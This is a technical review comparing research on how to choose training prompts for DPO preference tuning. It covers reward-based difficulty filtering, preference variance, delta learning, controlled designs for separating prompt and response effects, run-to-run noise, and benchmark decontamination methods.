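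| Training prompts | Tülu, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Tülu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

The easiest prompts did best in all four columns. When the researchers repeated the Tülu experiment with two other reward models, including ArmoRM, the easiest 30% of prompts again beat the full dataset on AlpacaEval 2, by 3.1 and 2.5 points.

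The AlpacaEval 2 gains are probably somewhat too high, because a setting usually scores better on a benchmark that helped to choose it. The researchers tried shares from 10% to 50% for Tülu, found that AlpacaEval 2 scores peaked at 30%, and suggest using this benchmark to choose the share. On Arena-Hard, the advantage over the full dataset was only 1.3 points for Tülu and 1.9 for Mistral, although the advantage over a random sample of the same size was larger.

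The Tülu results are also inconsistent. The random 30% included hard prompts and scored 33.5. The sets in the earlier comparison were only slightly smaller and contained no prompts from the hardest quarter, yet they averaged 29.5. Difficulty can't explain this four-point difference, which is almost as large as the difference between hard and easier prompts. The researchers may have changed a training setting between the experiments, or the score may vary more from run to run than it did across the three draws.

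### Does a low mean reward really mean a hard prompt?

A prompt could also have a low mean reward because it calls for a short answer. After training on the hardest quarter, Tülu's responses on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,502 in length, compared with 2,112 after training on easier prompts. Without the length correction, the advantage of easier prompts grows from 5 points to 13. UltraFeedback takes nearly 24,000 of its prompts from FLAN and two sets of truthfulness questions, and many of these need only a short answer. If Skywork gives short answers low scores, some prompts may be in the "hardest" quarter because their answers are short, not because they are difficult.

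Comparing reward scores across prompts is also risky in principle. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses are preferred, so training a reward model only on comparisons doesn't directly teach it to score responses to easier prompts higher. The rank correlation between Skywork and ArmoRM, which differ in their training data and loss, suggests that the scores are not arbitrary, but both models could be biased toward the same topics or toward long answers.

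The agreement with GPT-4o is the best evidence that mean reward tracks difficulty. It is hard to reconcile with Djuhera and colleagues' finding that rewards rise with labelled difficulty, especially as both studies include UltraFeedback. Differences in the studies' judges, reward models or responses could explain the contradiction. A developer could look for the cause by applying both measures to the same on-policy responses, and could check the effect of answer length by ranking prompts separately within each source dataset.

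Selecting by mean reward can also change the mix of subjects, since typical reward scores differ by topic. Xiao and colleagues evaluated their models only on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges open-ended responses. If the discarded 70% contained most of the difficult math, for example, the resulting drop in math ability might not show up on these benchmarks. In the Olmo 3 experiments, competition math scores kept improving with more data after AlpacaEval scores had begun to fall.

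### The argument for preference variance

Guo and colleagues instead start from the idea that a prompt is useful if the responses to it differ in quality. Their example of a prompt with low preference variance is "Are you an AI assistant?", since nearly all responses will be versions of "yes". Their example of a prompt with high variance is a request for help hacking a computer, which may draw both refusals and harmful instructions.

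Their theorem limits the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt to a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. The constant depends on $\beta$, the length of the responses and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The variance here comes from the log-ratios of the model in training, not from a separate reward model. The proof divides pairs of responses into two groups:

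1. In some pairs, the model is almost indifferent. The updates from these pairs nearly cancel, because each response is as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.
2. In the other pairs, the model has a clear preference. A standard result called Chebyshev's inequality shows that such pairs must be rare when the variance is small.

Because of the cube root, a prompt with one eighth of the variance has half the limit.

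But the proof does not describe DPO as developers run it. Before the first update, every log-ratio is zero, so the model gives both responses in each pair an equal probability of being preferred, and every prompt has zero preference variance. The theorem then implies that the first gradient is zero. In practice, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and training moves the model towards the chosen responses. The theorem gives a different result because its proof assumes that both responses are drawn at random and that one is labelled as chosen without any judge having preferred it, so the updates cancel.

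A second theorem is meant to justify measuring the variance with an external reward model. It adds error terms to the limit, one of which is twice the largest difference between the reward model's score for a response and the score implied by the model's log-ratio. Before the first update, the implied scores are all zero, so this term is at least 16 for prompt A in the example. Preference variance is at most 0.25, so the error term is far larger and the limit is of little use for choosing prompts.

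A simpler argument supports part of the idea. Suppose a noisy judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. At the first update, the pair pushes the model towards $i$ with weight 0.5 if the judge prefers $i$, and towards $j$ with the same weight otherwise. The average push towards $i$, or net weight, is therefore $p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is 0.1 when the probability is 0.6 and 0.48 when it is 0.98. A prompt's preference variance is the average square of this net weight over its response pairs, so prompts with low variance produce updates that mostly cancel.

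This applies when the labels are noisy. In most of their experiments, however, Guo and colleagues always chose the response with the highest reward and rejected the one with the lowest, so even a trivial difference in reward gives the pair its full initial weight. A low-variance prompt may then produce a large update in an almost arbitrary direction.

### Results for preference variance

Guo and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used Skywork to estimate each prompt's preference variance. They then trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest and a random half. The table shows results for two of their datasets, UltraFeedback and a collection of 33,000 user conversations from Chatbot Arena. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

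| Model | Dataset | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 32.2 | 34.9 / 31.0 | 34.8 / 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 30.0 | 33.6 / 28.8 | 32.9 / 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 19.6 | 31.0 / 17.7 | 30.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 20.4 | 29.1 / 18.0 | 28.2 / 16.7 |

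The high-variance half did best in all eight comparisons. Its lead over the random half ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points, and the researchers put the typical standard error at 1 to 2 points, so most of the differences are too small to be convincing by themselves. Since the high-variance half led every time, though, the effect is probably real but modest.

Training loss also fell faster on the high-variance half. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because a model can quickly learn to separate very different responses without becoming much better at answering.

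In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's original labels. They describe these labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Highest-variance 10% | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
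| All prompts | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The small set beat the full one on every measure, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Given the standard errors, it is safer to conclude that 10% of the prompts did about as well as all of them, which would be a large saving for anyone who pays for labels. But the experiment had no random 10% for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the result came from preference variance. The full-data model also did no better at its best intermediate checkpoint, although that is not quite the same as a short run, because the learning rate was still falling when the researchers saved it.

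### The conflict with RIP

Guo and colleagues favor prompts whose responses vary. Yu and colleagues take a large gap between the best and worst responses' scores as a sign that the prompt is unclear, so their method, RIP, keeps prompts where the gap is small. Both teams trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own responses, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

Yu and colleagues used raw WildChat prompts, many of them unclear. UltraFeedback is cleaner, so a wide range of responses there may more often mean that the model sometimes gives a good answer and could learn to do so reliably. But if unclear prompts fully explained why the studies differ, high variance should have been less useful on real user conversations than on UltraFeedback. Guo and colleagues found it more useful: on AlpacaEval 2, selecting high-variance prompts beat random selection by 2.6 and 3.4 points for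 Chatbot Arena prompts and by 1.3 and 0.2 for UltraFeedback. Unclear prompts could still matter if Chatbot Arena has far fewer of them than WildChat.

**Different measures of spread.** High preference variance does not require a large reward gap, as prompt A shows. Guo and colleagues compared the two by training on the half of the prompts with the largest gaps. They used two other datasets, HH-RLHF and WebGPT (a set of factual questions), and reward models of three sizes. The high-variance half beat the large-gap half in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In two of the six, the large-gap half even did slightly worse than the half with the lowest variance. Both teams therefore have evidence against choosing the prompts with the largest gaps. (Guo and colleagues also claim that the advantage of preference variance widens with the smallest reward model,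 but in their results it is greatest with the middle one.)

Preference variance depends on the scale of the reward scores. ArmoRM's scores lie close together, with a median gap of 0.042 in the RIP experiments, which gives a preference probability of only 0.51. On such a scale, preference variance is approximately one eighth of the ordinary variance of the scores. If a developer switched from Skywork to ArmoRM without rescaling the scores, preference variance would therefore rank prompts much as the reward gap does.

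The number of responses sampled per prompt also matters. Yu and colleagues used the highest- and lowest-reward responses out of 64. If rewards followed a normal distribution, these would be about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.3 for five responses. The worst of 64 may be a rare failure that reveals little about how the model usually answers.

A prompt can have a large reward gap because its best response is very good or because its worst is very bad. RIP also filters prompts by the length and score of the rejected response, and these two conditions produced nearly all of its improvement. RIP may therefore work mainly by removing prompts on which the model sometimes fails badly, which is closer to selecting prompts with high mean reward than prompts with low reward variance.

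This is the most convincing reconciliation, because preference variance does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Prompt A's worst response is better than prompt B's, and prompt A also has a higher mean reward, a smaller gap and a higher preference variance, so all three teams would prefer it. The remaining conflict is between two small effects, the effect of RIP's limit on the gap and the advantage of high-variance prompts.

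Xiao and colleagues found that prompts with low mean reward put Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at almost no disadvantage, but Yu and colleagues greatly improved the same model by removing prompts with poor rejected responses. Noise may explain the difference. A low score in UltraFeedback may often mean that a request is clear but demanding, and a capable model can still learn from it, whereas in WildChat it may more often mean that the prompt has no good answer.

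An experiment could separate these effects by dividing one pool of prompts into four groups, by whether the worst response scores high or low and whether preference variance is high or low. DPO would then be run separately on an equal number of prompts from each group. If the reconciliation is right, the group whose worst responses score high and whose variance is high should give the best results. Running the experiment on both WildChat and UltraFeedback would show how much the results depend on noise.

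The two approaches would still treat harmful requests differently. Guo and colleagues use a hacking request as an example of a valuable prompt, but RIP removed all requests of that kind from its WildChat data. Neither team measured how its selection affected safety.

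## Separating the effect of prompts from the effect of responses

The studies of difficulty ranked prompts by the rewards of sampled responses, so selecting prompts also selected responses. Nearly all comparisons of prompts have this problem, because changing the prompts also changes the responses, labels and reward gaps, and any of these could explain a change in benchmark scores.

Djuhera and colleagues trained the same SFT models on five open preference datasets, keeping the training settings constant. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised the HumanEval score of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.9 to 70.7, while UltraFeedback raised it only to 61.6. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the coding prompts, because the two datasets also have different responses, and a reward model agreed with the labels more often in the code dataset than in UltraFeedback.

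### Two controlled designs

In a fixed-prompt design, researchers keep the prompts and replace the responses. Any difference in the results must then come from the responses or their labels. In a fixed-method design, they change the prompts but generate responses with the same models and sampling settings, and use the same judge and rule for forming pairs.

The fixed-method design can't hold the responses constant when the prompts change, because an answer to one question rarely answers another. It therefore measures the total effect of changing the prompts under one method, including any effect that comes from a change in the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

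Which prompts work best may also depend on the method used to produce the responses. Suppose a developer compares chat prompts with math prompts. With judged responses from a pool of models, the chat prompts lead to an average score of 62 and the math prompts to 60. With responses from one large and one tiny model, the chat prompts lead to 61 and the math prompts to 63. Neither prompt set is better in general, but a developer who tried only one method would conclude that one of them was. Dong and colleagues came closest to testing all the combinations. They compared four prompt sets under two response methods and found that the method mattered far more than the prompts.

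A stricter version of the fixed-method design would match the prompt sets on reward gap and response length by keeping only pairs with similar values. If one set's advantage then disappeared, its prompts probably helped by producing a better contrast between chosen and rejected responses. The choice of prompts would still matter, because it affects that contrast.

### The same prompts with new responses

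Lambert and colleagues used a fixed-prompt design to test the pipeline behind Tülu 3. They took the prompts from three existing preference datasets (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref), discarded the responses and labels, and generated new ones. DPO on the new versions gave better results than DPO on the originals, and the prompts can't explain this gain because they were the same in both.

The test replaced responses and labels together, but for UltraFeedback the responses are the more likely cause. Its original responses came from models released in 2023 or earlier, and the choice among five judges had made little difference when the team held prompts and responses constant.

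The team's best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They suspect the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than it. The new mixture also had over four times as many pairs and many new kinds of prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the prompts.

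Scores fell when Curci and colleagues replaced the responses in a preference mixture built for OLMo 2 1B but kept its prompts. Many models had written the original responses, and an LLM judge had ranked them. The new responses came from just two models in the same family, and the larger model's response was always the preferred one. This shortcut, which Olmo 3 also used, is called delta learning, after the hypothesis that DPO needs only a reliable difference in quality, or delta, between the two responses.

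The researchers repeated the experiment with five pairs of models. The table shows how many points DPO added to the average score across seven benchmarks for the first four models and four benchmarks for OLMo 2.

| Model trained | Original responses | Two-model responses, average of five pairs | Two-model responses, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 3.18 | 0.55 | 1.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
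| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 4.80 | −0.14 | 0.67 |

For every model except Mistral, the best pair produced less than half the gain from the original responses. Mistral gained little from the original responses, and two of the five pairs produced at least as large a gain.

The prompts were probably not quite identical, because the researchers discarded any response that reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. This presumably removed some prompts that call for long answers, but they don't report how many. The amount of training was the same, since every run made 1,000 updates with 128 pairs each. The missing prompts are an implausible explanation for the fall from 3.18 points to 0.55, because they would have to account for most of the original benefit.

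The learning rates also differed. High rates damaged the models trained on two-model responses, so the researchers tried lower rates for part of the new data. This should have helped the new responses, so it doesn't explain their poor results.

### Why a single pair of models did worse

Curci and colleagues blame habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a share $p_c$ of its responses, the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$, and the two write independently. Now consider a classifier that looks only for bold text. If one response has it, the classifier picks that response when $p_c$ is the larger share, and the other response when $p_r$ is. If both or neither have it, the classifier guesses. The probability that it finds the chosen response is

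$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 70% and 20%, the classifier is right 75% of the time without measuring quality. DPO can use the same shortcut to widen its margin without improving the model's answers.

The mix of prompts determines which shortcuts are available. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of math responses and 20% of coding responses, and the smaller model does the reverse. In a dataset with equal amounts of math and code, both models use bold text half the time, so guessing which model wrote a response from bold text alone is 50% accurate. Within each subject, the accuracy is 80%, and a language model can use this shortcut because it can tell math from code. With a larger pool of models, a feature such as bold text appears sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, which makes it less useful as a shortcut.

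Length is one such habit. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such tendency but also gave poor results, so length can't be the whole explanation. Formatting may be part of it. On math word problems from GSM8K, a classifier trained on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and boxed answers, separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83 for one dataset and 1.00 for another.

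They then drew responses to the same prompts from nine models and picked the preferred responses using the models' benchmark scores instead of a judge. The gain for Qwen2 1.5B rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points, and the gain for Gemma 2 2B from 0.82 to 2.00. Mistral did not improve, and no model gained as much as it had from the original responses. This fits the explanation, but using nine models also changed the quality of the responses, so the experiment does not test style alone.

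### Why Olmo 3 found the opposite

Ettinger and colleagues got better results from delta learning than from the preference data for OLMo 2. A development version of their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6 over nine benchmarks after DPO on pairs of responses from Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, compared with 55.5 after DPO on the OLMo 2 data. They don't say whether the two datasets used the same prompts, so the responses may not be the only difference.

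The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. In the Olmo 3 experiment, delta learning scored 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.2 for the older data. Without that benchmark, which Curci and colleagues did not use, delta learning's average lead falls from 2.1 points to 0.9. Delta learning did worse on IFEval in both studies. It scored 78.6 in the Olmo 3 experiment, compared with 84.5 for the older data, and the original responses helped Curci and colleagues' models most on IFEval.

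Combining delta-learning pairs with pairs from a GPT judge raised the Olmo 3 average to 60.4, higher than either kind of pair achieved alone.

### New prompts with the same method

Tülu 3's comparison of reused and unused prompts had a fixed-method design, as did most of the experiments with filters. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar approach for Olmo 3 to test whether prompts on a subject improve the model's performance on it. They started with their nearly uniform base mixture of 100,000 prompts. In one set of experiments, they removed all the prompts on one subject. In another, they combined 50,000 prompts from the base mixture with 50,000 on a single subject. The table shows the results for code, math and chat.

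| Prompts | Average of nine benchmarks | HumanEval (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| Base mixture | 54.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Code removed | 53.6 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 |
| Code added | 51.1 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 |
| Math removed | 54.4 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 |
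| Math added | 53.3 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Chat removed | 53.1 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 39.3 |
| Chat added | 53.0 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 |

Adding coding prompts lowered the HumanEval score by almost 17 points, or about 28 of its 164 problems, while removing them lowered it by less than three points. The effects for math were similar but much smaller. Adding math prompts lowered the MATH score by 0.9 points, and removing them lowered it by 0.1. Removing chat prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score by six points, but adding more did not raise it.

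The drop in HumanEval after adding coding prompts is not enough to conclude that they harm coding. The score on LiveCodeBench, the other coding benchmark, rose by a point. HumanEval also fell sharply when the team removed prompts unrelated to code, so something other than coding ability may have affected it. For instance, the model could have changed how it formats its programs, and the scoring software could have failed to extract them. Without HumanEval, the average loss from adding code is 1.5 points instead of 3.2, and most of the remaining loss comes from AlpacaEval. Adding code also meant halving the rest of the mixture, which may explain the drop in chat performance.

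Ettinger and colleagues explain this by the contrast between the responses, which the subject of the prompt does not reliably predict. If a large and a tiny model both solve a simple Python exercise, the chosen program may differ from the rejected one only in having more comments, so DPO trains the model to write more comments. On a harder exercise, only the large model's program may run correctly, so the pair can teach the model about programming.

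They tested the importance of contrast in general when they updated the judged pipeline from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. With a better judge and stronger models writing the responses, the average score was 55.4, no higher than with the old data. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good. Requiring two of the four responses to each prompt to come from weaker models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst of the four raised it to 57.4. But they don't report how contrast varied by subject, so we can only guess that the coding prompts produced too little of it. Running the chosen and rejected programs against test cases would test that guess.

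The success of Code-Preference-Pairs is at least consistent with this explanation. DPO on that dataset added 12.8 points to Llama's HumanEval score and 11.9 points to Qwen 2.5 7B's. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that faults such as syntax errors and missing features make the worse response in each pair easier to identify. By contrast, the coding and math prompts that Lambert and colleagues generated from personas did not improve the skills they targeted. The subject of the prompts therefore seems to be a poor predictor of which skills DPO will improve.

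### Earlier evidence from reinforcement learning

An older experiment separates the effect of prompts from the effect of preference data more cleanly than is possible with DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO is an online method, in which the model generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. The prompts need no labelled pairs, so researchers can change them while keeping the reward model and its training data the same.

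To test prompts that closely match a benchmark, the team first trained Tülu 2 13B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, on math questions from the GSM8K training set. Training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. But a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback gave worse results with math prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because it could not judge math answers reliably. New prompts are of little use if the reward model cannot judge the answers to them, and the same should apply to a judge that labels pairs for DPO.

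For general use, Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then sampled 60,908 prompts from this pool to match UltraFeedback's original number. The table shows the average score across all benchmarks for four reward models, which differed in size and in whether they were trained on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Prompts with added math and code |
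|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The added prompts lowered the average slightly in all four cases and did not consistently improve math or coding. The team attributes this to UltraFeedback already being diverse enough, so that the extra math and code prompts only displaced other useful ones. With Llama 3 8B as the starting point, the average fell much more, from 65.8 to 58.9, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

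Ivison and colleagues rank the prompts for PPO as the least important of the four ingredients they studied, after preference data, the algorithm and the reward model. In DPO, the prompts are part of the preference data, which they rank first, so this ranking doesn't carry over.

### How much of a difference could be noise?

Even a well-controlled comparison is of little use if the measured difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. Lambert and colleagues list 14 of the preference mixtures they tried for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The mixtures' average scores range from 60.54 for prompts reused from SFT alone to 62.27 for the best mixture. Mixtures next to each other in the ranking differ by at most 0.3 points.

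The team reports no repeated DPO runs for these mixtures, but it repeated SFT with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

If DPO on the smaller model varies as little as SFT did, 14 identical mixtures would typically span about 0.4 points. The observed range of 1.73 points would then reflect real differences, although the order of neighboring mixtures would still be uncertain. If the standard deviation were 0.5, 14 identical mixtures would typically span 1.7 points, nearly the entire observed range. The best of them would also look about 0.85 points better than it really was, because the team picked the highest score.

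Repeated runs would help, but the number needed depends heavily on how much scores vary between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points, a developer would need three or four runs per mixture if the standard deviation between runs were 0.13 points, but about 44 if it were 0.5. One DPO run of the smaller Tülu 3 model took ten hours on eight GPUs, so 44 runs of each of two mixtures would take about 7,000 GPU-hours.

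Training settings can also matter more than the choice of mixture. An early version of Tülu 3 scored 57.3 after one pass over the same UltraFeedback data and 53.4 after three, with otherwise identical settings. The learning-rate experiments with the 70-billion-parameter model suggested that a setting that suits one prompt set may be wrong for another. A fair comparison would therefore tune the settings separately for each prompt set, with the same number of attempts for each.

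Choosing among many mixtures can also overfit the data to the benchmarks used to compare them. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of benchmarks and did not look at their models' scores on it during development.

### Test questions among the training prompts

A prompt set can also look better than it is because it contains test questions. UltraFeedback included questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. Because GPT-4's scores reward truthfulness, DPO trains the model to prefer truthful answers to questions it is later tested on.

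Leakage is a particular risk in fixed-method comparisons because one prompt set may contain test questions that the other lacks. In a fixed-prompt comparison, any leaked test questions appear in both versions, although one version may have better answers to them.

A large gain on a benchmark does not prove leakage. In the DPO experiments by Ivison and colleagues, preference data built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 67.4, so DPO can greatly improve this score without UltraFeedback's prompts. To detect leakage, developers have to inspect the prompts, a process called decontamination.

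Lambert and colleagues compared prompts with test questions by looking for shared 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive tokens. The method has three steps:

1. Mark every token in the test question that belongs to an 8-gram also found in a given training prompt.
2. Count the question as leaked if this marks more than half of its tokens.
3. Treat the whole training dataset as contaminated if it leaks more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

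Suppose a training prompt repeats 12 consecutive tokens of a 20-token test question. Those 12 tokens contain five 8-grams, which together cover all 12, so the method marks 60% of the question and counts it as leaked. If the training prompt instead copied the whole question but changed the 7th and 14th tokens, the longest shared run would be six tokens, and the method would mark nothing even though the two questions were almost the same.

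When a dataset contained questions from the benchmarks used in development, the team removed the whole dataset if the model did not need it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. It removed every dataset that contained questions from the second set of benchmarks. The team deleted 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of math problems, because of overlap with MATH, and 3.5% of a coding dataset because of overlap with HumanEval.

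The researchers also tried embeddings, which can in principle catch paraphrases, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrased test question from one on a similar subject. Matching 8-grams worked better and also caught math problems in which only the numbers differed. Under the 2% threshold, however, a dataset could contain 16 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and still pass.

Ettinger and colleagues describe a more elaborate tool, which they developed for the data used in pretraining and the other early stages of Olmo 3. It gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. If $U_e$ is the set of distinct n-grams in the test question and $U_t$ the set in a stretch of training text, the overlap is

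$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

Here idf stands for inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for n-grams found in fewer documents. If a question has four n-grams with weights of 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the training text contains all of them except one with weight 1, the overlap is 9/10, while an unweighted count would give 3/4. If the text contained only the two n-grams with weight 1, the overlap would be 2/10 instead of 2/4. Stock phrases such as "which of the following is" therefore cause few false positives.

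The tool also looks for the answer near the question. When a test has both, the question normally counts for 75% of the score and the answer for 25%, with adjustments for length. A shared background passage alone, such as an encyclopedia article on the Eiffel Tower, is weak evidence of leakage, since the passage in the test may have come from the same public source.

Text matching can still miss translations and thorough paraphrases. It also doesn't address training prompts that imitate a benchmark without copying it, such as those written around IFEval's constraint types. A developer can test for that kind of overfitting by using constraint types that don't appear in the training prompts.
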